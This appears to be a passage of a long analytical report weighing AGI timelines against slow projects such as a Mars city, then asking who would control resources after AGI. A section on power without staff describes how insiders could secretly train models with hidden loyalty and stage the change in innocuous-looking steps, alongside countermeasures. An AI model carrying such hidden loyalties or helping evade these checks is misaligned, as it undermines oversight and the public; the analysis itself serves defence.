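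The dates changed several more times in 2026. On 8 February, Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first because it might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take "20+" years (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). The first flights to Mars were now "about 5 to 7 years" away (SpacePolicyOnline, *Musk Embraces the Moon*). In June, SpaceX still aimed to fly uncrewed cargo there as early as 2028 (Gioino, *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX if he can*, 2026). In July, Musk expected people on Mars within five years and thousands of them within 10 to 12 (TMTPost, *马斯克绘太空蓝图*). In December, he expected the first landing, without a crew, in five to six years (Kommersant, *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет*, 2026).

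In 2016 the first uncrewed flight was planned for 2018, and in 2026 the first uncrewed landing is still five or six years away. The Moon plan has begun to slip as well. SpaceX had told investors to expect an uncrewed landing there in March 2027, but Musk now expects it in 2028 (胡, 2026, *马斯克：SpaceX有望2028年实现无人登月*). Musk responds to such comparisons by saying that he may be late but he delivers. According to The Daily Beast, The New York Times counted more than 600 of his public predictions and commitments and found that he had delivered fewer than one in five as promised.

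There is no firm date for a large settlement on Mars. SpaceX's board will give Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people there. Gioino points out that the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing gives no date for the colony. Outside estimates are much later than Musk's. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*, a 2019 article by Dvorsky, cites the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell's estimate that it would take 50 to 100 years for substantial numbers of people to live in self-sustaining towns there. The United Arab Emirates was aiming for a city of 600,000 by 2117.

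The calculations below use 2052 as the completion date. Musk's minimum of 20 years, counted from February 2026, ends in 2046. If a Mars city ran late by the same percentage as the median dam, it would be ready in mid-2051, or near the end of 2054 with the mean dam's delay. Comparing the city to dams is still generous to SpaceX, because people have thousands of years of experience building dams and none building on Mars.

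### A generation that has to grow up

Raising human intelligence genetically has a similar completion date for a different reason. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, estimates each one's potential from its DNA and implants the most promising. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 11 IQ points on average, if the genetic predictions were good enough. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with the predictors available then.

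A larger gain would require several rounds of selection. Shulman and Bostrom discuss growing eggs and sperm from the selected embryos' own cells and combining these into new embryos, so that a generation would take months in a laboratory instead of about 25 years. They thought five such rounds might add up to 65 points. The technique doesn't yet exist for humans. Even if it did, the last embryo would still have to grow into an adult.

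A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 will turn 25 in 2052. If AGI arrives in 2030, that child will be three. AGI might lead to better genetic predictors or safer ways of editing DNA, but children born afterwards would grow up even later. It might also lead to a drug or gene therapy that makes adults more intelligent, which would achieve the original goal without the children.

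### The chance that AGI comes first

The LEAP experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050, and their 75% point is 2065. Linear interpolation between the two gives a 53% chance that AGI arrives before a project due in 2052, or 43% without the panel's assumption that AGI arrives this century. A forecaster who shares these estimates should therefore consider either order about equally likely.

For forecasters with early medians, the result depends on how much probability they give to late dates. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder had a median of January 2030 but didn't reach 90% until October 2070. A lognormal curve through those two points, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, gives about 85% by 2052. The table compares these forecasts with the invented timeline from the start of the report, which has a median in late 2029. The last column assumes that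 the project takes 50% longer than planned and finishes in 2065.

| Forecast | AGI before 2052 | AGI before 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AGI comes this century | 53% | 75% |
| LEAP experts, without that assumption | 43% | 60% |
| Lifland in August 2026 (Automated Coder) | 85% | 89% |
| Invented timeline, median late 2029 | at least 91% | at least 91% |

The project's delay matters most to people who expect AGI late. Under the forecasts of the panel's experts, a 13-year delay raises the chance that AGI arrives first from 43% to 60%. Someone who expects AGI early barely needs to consider the delay, but for someone whose median forecast is 2050, evidence about how late large projects run is nearly as useful as evidence about AI.

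The ideal milestone would be machines that can build a Mars city, but none of these forecasts is for that. An Automated Coder only writes software, and the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work. The chance that such machines arrive before 2052 must be lower than the table suggests, though Lifland has moved his dates much earlier since August, which raises his figures.

### The speed-up factor

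If a project is due in year *P*, but AGI arrives earlier, in year *A*, and makes the rest of the work go *k* times faster, the project will instead finish in year *A* + (*P* − *A*)/*k*. For example, if AGI arrives in 2030, a project due in 2052 has 22 years of work left, which would then take 22/*k* years.

| Speed-up factor | Remaining work takes | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 22 years | 2052 |
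| 1.5 | 14.7 years | late 2044 |
| 2 | 11 years | 2041 |
| 5 | 4.4 years | 2034 |
| 20 | 1.1 years | 2031 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first few multiples of speedup. Speeding the project up by a factor of 5 saves 17.6 years, and going from 5 to 20 saves only another 3.3. As the factor grows, its size soon matters less than when AGI starts work. If developers finish AGI in 2030 but builders can't use it on the project until 2033, a project sped up by a factor of 5 finishes in late 2036 instead of 2034.

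The project may therefore finish well ahead of its old schedule, but whoever directs the AGI will have a large say in what it builds. SpaceX has tried to control both the project and the AI. It acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes. If another company or a government builds AGI first, SpaceX may have to rent it, or somebody else may take over the project. Whoever takes over might also prefer another goal. A million people on Mars would need air, food, schools and protection from radiation. Someone who wants only metals or a research station could do without the million settlers and finish much sooner.

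### What AGI cannot hurry

A large speed-up in most of the work can still give a modest speed-up overall. Suppose AGI does three-quarters of the remaining 22 years of work 20 times faster but can't accelerate the last quarter. The first 16.5 years shrink to about ten months and the other 5.5 years stay as they are, so the project takes 6.3 years, a speed-up of 3.5 times. Even if AGI did the first part instantly, the project would be only 4 times faster.

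The orbits of the planets fix part of the schedule for Mars. *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk explained that a ship can make the six-month trip economically only once every 26 months. A ship can leave for the Moon every ten days, and the trip takes two days. Over 22 years, that gives about ten chances to reach Mars and 800 to reach the Moon.

The wait matters most when engineers need to see how one landing went before they design the next ship. If a settlement needed six rounds of flights, each depending on the last, the five gaps between them would take almost 11 years and the final trip another six months. A 22-year plan would then go about 1.9 times faster at best, however good the engineers were. AGI could loosen this limit by sending many different designs in the same window, so that one window yielded as much information as several, or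 by building ships powerful enough to leave at other times. After the first robots had set up a workshop on Mars, they could test new equipment there without waiting for Earth. They would need to work independently anyway, since a radio signal from Earth can take 20 minutes to arrive.

The number of ships is also a constraint. At 100 people per ship, a colony of a million would need 10,000 passenger flights, or 1,000 in each of ten launch windows. Fitting these flights into the two windows that fall within 4.4 years would take 5,000 passenger ships at a time, plus cargo ships.

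Some tests take as long as the process they are testing. Dvorsky notes that doctors have no data on people who have spent much more than a year in weightlessness, and that nobody knows whether women could safely carry a pregnancy in Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Better biology might predict the answers, but a cautious regulator would still want to watch some children grow up under those conditions, which takes about 18 years, before letting a hundred thousand families move there. The project's directors could skip this test if they were willing to take the risk on the settlers' behalf.

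The need for permission can also slow a project. AGI could write a planning application or an environmental assessment in minutes, but it couldn't shorten a legally required period for public objections. A government that wanted a Mars city badly enough could remove many of these legal delays, with or without AGI. People can also refuse to take part. Louis Friedman, a co-founder of the Planetary Society, points out in Dvorsky's article that magazines of the 1940s and 1950s promised colonies in Antarctica and under the sea, both of which are far easier to reach than Mars. People built only a few bases in those places.

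How much all this reduces the speed-up factor depends on the project. A solar farm consists of standard parts that robots could make and install in enormous numbers, so its factor might be high. The factor might be close to 1 for a nuclear waste store, because its builders must study a particular site and convince the people who live near it, and it is exactly 1 for the genetically selected children.

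### The industrial explosion

The remaining limits are robots, energy and materials, and AGI might remove these limits by producing more of each. Forecasters call the rapid improvement of AI by AI an intelligence explosion. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a physical counterpart, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.

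They expect it to happen in three stages:

- AI directs human workers, telling each of them what to do and how to do it. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the human workers. With current physical technology and fully automated thinking, the whole system of robots and factories might double about once a year.
- Very small machines build things atom by atom or molecule by molecule. By analogy with living cells and insects, such machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

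The second stage matters most for a project due in 2052, and today's economies allow a rough check of whether doubling in one year is realistic. A rich country's machines, buildings and other capital are worth around three years of its output. If the country needed no workers, consumed nothing and turned all its output into new capital, its capital would grow by a third a year, compounded continuously, and double in about two years, ignoring wear. To double in one year, the capital would have to be twice as productive, which seems possible for well-run robot factories. It is harder to believe that the owners would consume nothing, and mines, power lines and ports take years to build today.

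The doubling time determines how fast the speed-up factor would grow. Suppose robots start on the Mars city in 2030 at the old human pace, and their pace then rises in proportion to their number. If that number doubles every *d* years, they will finish 22 years' worth of work after *d* × log₂(1 + 22 × ln 2/*d*) years.

| Robots double every | Remaining work takes | Average speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
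| 1 year | 4.0 years | 5.5 |
| 3 years | 7.8 years | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 10.1 years | 2.2 |

If the number of robots doubles every year, they do about half of the work in the final year. An observer in 2032 might see only a small part of the city standing and wrongly conclude that it was decades from completion. The calculation assumes that the robots can divide the work among themselves, but more robots would not shorten the 26 months between launch windows.

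The first stage may matter sooner than the other two, because it needs no robots. A company could give every builder an AI adviser as soon as the AI existed. But the tenfold figure seems high for large construction projects, because much of their delay comes from permits, finance and changes of plan, which advice to builders doesn't fix.

### What a Dyson sphere would take

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the growth of industry in general, which leaves open how long any particular technology would take. Denain and Ho (2026) complain that hardly anybody works this out. Their essay, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter and gives their own views. It illustrates the problem with the Dyson sphere, a vast collection of structures around a star that captures most of its light.

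Ajeya Cotra has argued that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho break this argument into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that AI will improve extremely quickly once it does all AI research. The second is that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding these technologies back. They think people have neglected the second claim, since the date of any invention depends on how hard it is as well as on who is trying.

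They propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time or resources needed. For example, one might assume that each AI worker matches a good remote employee and runs on a single high-end chip. Economic growth is a poor substitute, because even if we knew that AGI would multiply world output by a hundred, we still wouldn't know whether people had reached the stars.

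A Dyson sphere is a good first example because its energy is easy to calculate. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26, which is 19 trillion times as much. That is 44 doublings, so an industry that started at humanity's current energy use in 2030 and doubled every year would capture the Sun's whole output in 2074.

The essay cites Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. At three weeks per doubling, 44 doublings would take only two and a half years. But the first 13 would already use all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The other 31 would have to happen in space, with different equipment and with material from the Moon, asteroids or other planets. The system's doubling time on the ground is weak evidence of how fast industry could grow in space, so two and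 a half years is a lower limit under very favourable assumptions.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe and a procedure for taking planets apart. According to Denain and Ho, Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. The analysis shows that known physics allows such a project, but not that anyone could build the probes, which would have to land in an unfamiliar star system and copy themselves from local rock without help.

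Engineering studies of this kind have sometimes been right long before anyone could build the result. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels, but not gunpowder, could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples and that a full list might look much worse. They also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs at the level of human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But a failure by expert-level AIs wouldn't show that smarter ones would also fail.

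Compared with a Dyson sphere, a Mars city is a small and fairly conventional project. It needs many rockets, power plants and sealed buildings, but no new physics and perhaps no new kind of machine. If AGI can expand industry anywhere near as fast as Davidson and Hadshar describe, launch windows and human biology will probably delay the city longer than a shortage of equipment will.

### Should a slow project wait?

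If AGI may soon do the work five times faster, it may not be worth starting a decades-long project now. People who plan journeys to other stars have thought about a similar question, since a faster ship built a century later might overtake one that leaves today. In *Interstellar Travel: The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress* (2006), Andrew Kennedy calculated the best time to leave, using a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, as the example.

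The simplest version of the calculation assumes that ships get faster at a steady rate *g*. If the voyage takes *T* years with today's ship, a ship that leaves after *t* years arrives *t* + *T* × e^(−*gt*) years from now. At first, each year of waiting shortens the voyage by more than a year, so ships that leave later arrive sooner. This stops being true after ln(*gT*)/*g* years, when the voyage takes 1/*g* years, so that is the best time to leave.

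Take a voyage that would last 1,000 years today and ships that get 2% faster every year.

| Departure | Voyage | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 years | in 1,000 years |
| In 100 years | 135 years | in 235 years |
| In 150 years | 50 years | in 200 years |
| In 200 years | 18 years | in 218 years |

Travellers who leave in year 150 will arrive earliest. A later ship will overtake anyone who leaves before then.

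The same reasoning doesn't justify SpaceX stopping work on Mars until AGI arrives, mainly because a project on Earth can adopt a new tool at any time, whereas a starship's crew can't change engines halfway. Suppose again that the Mars city has 26 years of work left at the end of 2026, and that AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and makes the work 5 times faster. If people keep working until then, 22 years of work remain, which AGI finishes in 4.4 years. If they stop and wait, all 26 years of work remain and AGI takes 5.2 years, so the city is finished about ten months later.

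If AGI speeds up work by a factor of *k*, each year of human work before it arrives brings completion forward by 1/*k* years. Waiting therefore never makes the project finish sooner, unless the early work commits the builders to a bad design, but it does save money. Four years of rocket building at today's prices brings completion forward by ten months if the factor is 5, and by less than three months if it is 20. A company that only cares about the completion date might reasonably spend its money on something else. This depends on AGI coming when expected. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, people who worked steadily will have two years of work left, while those who waited will still have all 26. With a factor of 5, the first group finishes in mid-2051 and the second in early 2056.

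Kennedy's ships also improve at a known, steady rate. AGI would be more like a sudden jump at an unknown date, so the planner cannot calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile. Rockets also improve because engineers learn from building them, which would stop if every space company waited for better ones. AGI would still arrive, because AI companies are working on it for other reasons, but a space company that had closed its factories would have little experience or equipment for the AGI to use.

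The last difference is that everyone planning the voyage in Kennedy's problem can decide when to board, and only the arrival date is at stake. A company that waits for AGI has no guarantee of being allowed to use it. A company that already has rockets, launch sites and permits when AGI arrives has something to bargain with, and whoever runs the faster project may find it worth including. That bargaining position could matter much more than the ten months gained by working now.

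## Which people would control resources on Earth after AGI?

A space company's rockets and launch sites give it bargaining power only with people who need them, and whoever runs AGI may need much less from others than any earlier ruler or employer did. If AI systems do what their operators want, humans stay in control, but it still matters who the operators are. The same system could be operated by a chief executive, a government or millions of paying customers. Control could end up with a few people inside one organisation, with one country, or with whoever owns the machines. These outcomes can also combine, for example if a small group takes over the leading country.

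### Power without staff or soldiers

A dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who collect taxes and engineers who keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, leak or strike, which limits what the dictator can do. A chief executive who wanted to break the law on a large scale would face the same limit. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed one person, the limit would largely disappear.

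Suppose 200 people must keep a plot secret, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people have to know, that chance rises to 82%. The 2% risk per person is only illustrative, since real plotters choose loyal helpers, but a smaller group is still much more likely to keep the secret.

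Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could undo one of the causes of democracy. The Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because an educated, free population made a country more competitive. Once AI does the work, a government no longer needs such a population to compete. He adds that military coups have been common wherever people could get away with them. This evidence is all historical, and nobody knows how well it applies to AI.

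A small group could get the AI to obey it in several ways. A head of state could openly order that military AI systems obey only them. An executive or engineer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and armies and ministries could later adopt it. A company's leaders could also keep their best model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade before anyone else had a comparable one.

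Sceptics reply that making a company's models serve one person would be very hard. Changing whom a model obeys takes skilled people and probably months of training. Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave, and staff, shareholders and regulators would object to one that put a single person in charge. Safety researchers have left OpenAI before, criticised it and joined or founded competitors. A chief executive who is already extremely rich would also risk prison, and would need a large enough lead that rival companies and governments couldn't stop the plan.

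These obstacles are real today, but most depend on human staff. Once AI systems train other AI systems, fewer employees will be able to notice or object. A plotter could also divide the change into steps that look harmless. One step might make every model follow the latest version of the specification, and another might let a single executive approve new versions. Governments face fewer such obstacles, because a president or prime minister may already have legal authority over the armed forces.

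Several checks could replace the ones that disappear. Companies and armies could require several people to approve any change to an AI system's instructions, keep logs that nobody can alter, and let outside auditors search for hidden loyalties. An army could buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would not affect all of the army's systems. Developers could also train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including their operators, because a completely obedient model would help an operator do so.

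In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress, but argue that people can also have power because they are able to destroy things, even when nobody needs their work. AI may put dangerous abilities, such as engineering viruses, within reach of many people, and a political system might turn some of that power into a say in making laws. This seems a poor foundation for democracy, because the same abilities would let a single extremist kill many people, and a government with better AI might take those abilities away.

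### A country that outgrows the others

People who control one country still have to contend with other countries. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The obvious way to gain one is through military force, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis its author calls speculative, examines whether a country could do so through economic growth alone.

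Suppose a country produces 25% of world output, about the share of the United States. Suppose also that after AGI its output doubles every year, the rate that Davidson and Hadshar consider possible for robots and factories, while the rest of the world's output doubles every two years. The ratio of the country's output to the rest of the world's starts at 1 to 3 and doubles every two years. The table also gives the country's share if other countries steal its technology after four years and then match its growth, and its share if they instead buy its AI services from the start and their output doubles every 15 months.

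| Years after AGI | No copying | Theft after 4 years | Trade in AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% | 37% |
| 6 | 73% | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 91% | 57% | 57% |

Without copying, the country produces more than half of world output after a little over three years. Nobody else becomes poorer in absolute terms. After ten years, the other countries' combined output has grown 32-fold, but the leader's has grown 1,024-fold.

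If rivals steal the leader's technology and then grow only as fast as the leader, its share stays constant. But they might grow faster, because copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States while they were adopting existing technology. If the rivals doubled every nine months from the fourth year on, the leader's share would fall from 57% to 40% in three years.

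Forethought gives a reason why the largest economy might grow fastest. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which are also labour, so its growth rate may rise as it gets bigger. In a simple version, output *Y* grows at the rate *kY*, where *k* is a constant, which gives

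*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

If two economies start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger one's share then rises even though both follow the same growth formula. It produces 86% of the total once it has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold. The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can only describe growth before physical limits matter. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

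Trade makes this harder for a country that starts with 25% of world output. The other countries could trade freely with each other and act as one economy three times its size, which would then outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before this process works in its favour. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's can, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73%. One historical case is weak evidence for such a large number, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

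The country leading in AGI can't simply close its borders, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines a scenario in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

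Preventing other countries from learning the technology would be much harder. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any model that a company sells access to, and can take apart any robot or chip they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by telling German workers how to use German factories to build better robots, but those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If several AI companies competed for this business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

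Secrecy might become easier once AI does all the research, since a spy would have few employees to recruit. But the leading government would still have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a US-led alliance that extends its controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

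The members of an alliance would have some reason to hesitate before excluding others. If 51 of 100 equal partners can exclude the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding promises might reassure them, and within a single country, the government can prevent such a split.

Forethought leaves out military responses, which is a serious omission. In the example without copying, the rest of the world's share of output falls from 75% to 9% in ten years. Governments that saw this coming would have good reason to sabotage or attack the leader while they still could, so the leader could become dominant peacefully only if they did not.

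A single company would find this even harder. Forethought considers one that monopolises the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines. If this capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months, exceeding the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If it doubled once a year, overtaking everyone else would take almost nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly and prevent government intervention throughout. The author originally thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely, but later judged fast growth more plausible if AI first improves its own software very rapidly.

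### What happens to labour's share of income

If no single group or country takes control, income will still be divided between workers and the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and companies. Workers now receive about 60% of income as wages. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, capital's share will rise towards 100%.

Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20% more machines per worker. In a standard model where σ is constant, with *K* for capital and *L* for labour,

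capital's share ÷ labour's share is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^((σ−1)/σ).

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker then grows a hundredfold.

| σ | Capital's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 1% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 5 | 96% |

When σ is below 1, extra machines are worth little without people to use them, so most of the gain goes to wages. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that σ has been below 1 in the United States. Trammell and Patel therefore think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that accumulating capital has always tended to increase inequality. They expect it to do so once robots can operate and build other robots.

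The effect on people depends on who owns the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many of the rest own little besides a house, which can't be used to make robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

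The gap could keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one fortune grows by 20% a year and another by 15%, their ratio rises more than eightfold in 50 years. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. New entrepreneurs have often overtaken old fortunes, but that would stop if the new entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by the existing rich.

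Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, combining cheap labour with imported machines and knowledge. Trammell and Patel expect that after full automation, countries' relative incomes would depend roughly on how much capital each had per person at the start. Oil or minerals would help only a few countries, since about 5% of world income comes from natural resources.

### How far labour's share would fall

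In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. It could stop at 60%, 70% or 80%. For labour's share to approach zero, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. People will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for saving. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after depreciation, capital will keep growing only if its return before depreciation stays above 33%, however many machines already exist.

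An industry that doubled every year would easily pass that test until it ran short of land, energy or materials, as it eventually would. Albrecht's objection is therefore strong against the claim that capital's share of income would reach exactly 100%, but much weaker against the claim that capital would receive most of the income for a long period. Even if capital's share were 70%, ownership would matter much more than it does now.

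Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches an outcome close to Trammell and Patel's from a different starting point. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Firms will then pay a worker no more than it would cost to have computers do the same job. In the long run, labour's share can't exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

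where *Q* is the computing power of all machines and *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce everyone's work. As *Q* grows, this limit falls towards zero, and most income goes to the owners of computers.

The fall could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. If reproducing a person's work takes as much computation as a whole brain performs, computing power must grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million (23 to 30 doublings) before the limit for eight billion people falls to 1%. The limit would fall much sooner if AI needed far less computation than a brain to do the same job, as computers already do for arithmetic.

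Wages don't have to fall when workers' share of income shrinks. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. The argument assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If land and energy are also scarce, the AI economy could outbid the zone for them, although Restrepo expects AGI to help increase their supply. Even if total wages rise, some people's pay can fall sharply. If automation is held back by a lack of good enough algorithms, a new program can suddenly lower the pay of everyone with a particular skill. Pay changes more gradually if the limit is computing power.

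In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share when σ, here measured between labour and AI, is above 1. It raises wages when σ is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary physical capital in production. If α is a third, both conditions hold for every σ between 1 and 3, so workers could be better off even as their share of the economy shrinks.

Labour would also keep a substantial share of income if some essential work always needed people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers a physical task that machines can never do. In its main case, if physical work has a weight of 30% in production, workers keep 30% of income however much computing power grows. AGI that does most but not all work might leave such a task to people for years. But the result depends on machines never learning the task, and nobody has identified a physical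 job that machines clearly could never learn.

People may also prefer some services because a human provides them, as the economist Alex Imas explained on a podcast with Patel and Trammell. A doctor might leave the diagnosis and paperwork to AI but still deliver the news, and patients might pay extra for that. In one of Imas's experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they learned there would be 500 copies, their offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print stayed the same. They seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist.

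Trammell doubts that such services will keep labour's share of income from falling. A Mongolian economist centuries ago might have expected people with enough horses, yurts and yogurt to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny part of all spending. The people who save most, and who would in time own most of the wealth, may also want more computers or spacecraft rather than more human company. Imas thinks the data are too poor to forecast confidently either way.

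### Taxes and shared ownership

Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily and progressively, and to coordinate these taxes internationally. A country would have trouble imposing such a tax alone. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can put all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other, but at a 100% return it takes only a year.

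Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax means investments must earn 10% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, which lowers output and wages. This objection weakens as labour's share falls, since people without capital would have little wage income to lose. Governments could avoid part of the problem by taxing consumption or land instead. A land tax wouldn't raise enough on its own while natural resources earn only about 5% of income.

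The form of redistribution affects control as well as income. With a universal basic income, the government sends everyone regular payments. Imas worries that people who can no longer sell their labour would depend on whoever is in power to keep paying. With universal basic capital, people would own shares instead, which would make them harder to cut off. But somebody has to choose the shares, and a portfolio of today's leading AI companies could become worthless if a robotics company overtook them.

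### Would property rights survive?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people debating the economics of AI often leave their most important assumptions unstated. One such assumption is that people will keep their property after AGI arrives. Some investors even expect shares in AI companies to be worth whole galaxies one day.

The case against this is that a legal title gives control only while someone with enough force upholds it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had more military power and took it. After AGI, most shareholders would have no army or AI of their own, so they would keep their property only if the people commanding the AI chose to respect it. A group that had just carried out a coup would have little reason to. Well-meaning leaders might not respect it either, since they may see no point in preserving the distribution of wealth that happened to exist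 when AGI arrived.

Property rights might survive AGI because nobody decides to abolish them. If developers train AI systems to obey the law and serve their customers, the systems will keep recognising contracts and titles. The politicians and executives who could change this are mostly rich themselves. They would also be very busy during the transition, and a complete redesign of ownership would be hard to agree on quickly.

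People could also keep their property without having much control. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the AI systems. Investors become billionaires and trillionaires but have less power than the committee. SpaceX's investors other than Musk could be in a similar position, since he controls the shareholder votes. Governments can also take much of the value of property without abolishing ownership, either by taxing property or by issuing new shares to the public.

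Whether property rights survive AGI depends largely on who controls the AI. If power stays divided among companies, courts and elected governments, today's shareholders will probably keep much of what they own, minus taxes. If a small group takes over, that group will decide how much their shares are worth.

### Arrival in 2028 or in 2050

If AGI arrives in 2028, today's leading companies, countries and shareholders will mostly still lead, and there will be little time to change the rules. American states took until 1913 to ratify the income tax amendment that Congress proposed in 1909. A worldwide tax on capital would need agreement from many more governments, some of which would gain by staying out.

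Shared ownership also takes time to build. Suppose a government invests 1% of national output every year in a public fund that earns 5% a year, while the economy grows by 2% a year and the country's capital is worth three years of output. A fund started at the end of 2026 would own 0.7% of the capital by the end of 2028 and about 11% by the end of 2050. A government could move faster by taking shares directly from companies, but that would be much more controversial.

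Poor countries would also benefit if AGI came later. Suppose a country has a fifth of the average income of rich countries and grows by 6% a year while they grow by 2%. After 22 more years, it would reach 47% of their income. If full automation then fixed relative incomes, as Trammell and Patel expect, the country's relative income would permanently be more than twice what it would have been without the delay.

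But existing advantages also grow during those years. An investor who earns 7% a year while others earn 5% increases their wealth relative to the others by about 4% in two years and 57% in 24. A leading company could use the time to buy chips and competitors and hire talent. New companies and rising countries might instead overtake the current leaders, so it is much harder to predict who would benefit if AGI arrives late.

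The speed of growth after AGI matters as well as when AGI arrives. If two countries' economies follow the same growth path but one is six months ahead, the leader's economy is about 1% larger when output doubles every 30 years, 41% larger when it doubles every year, and 64 times as large when it doubles every month. Even if other countries had spent decades catching up, one country could therefore still become dominant if growth became fast enough.

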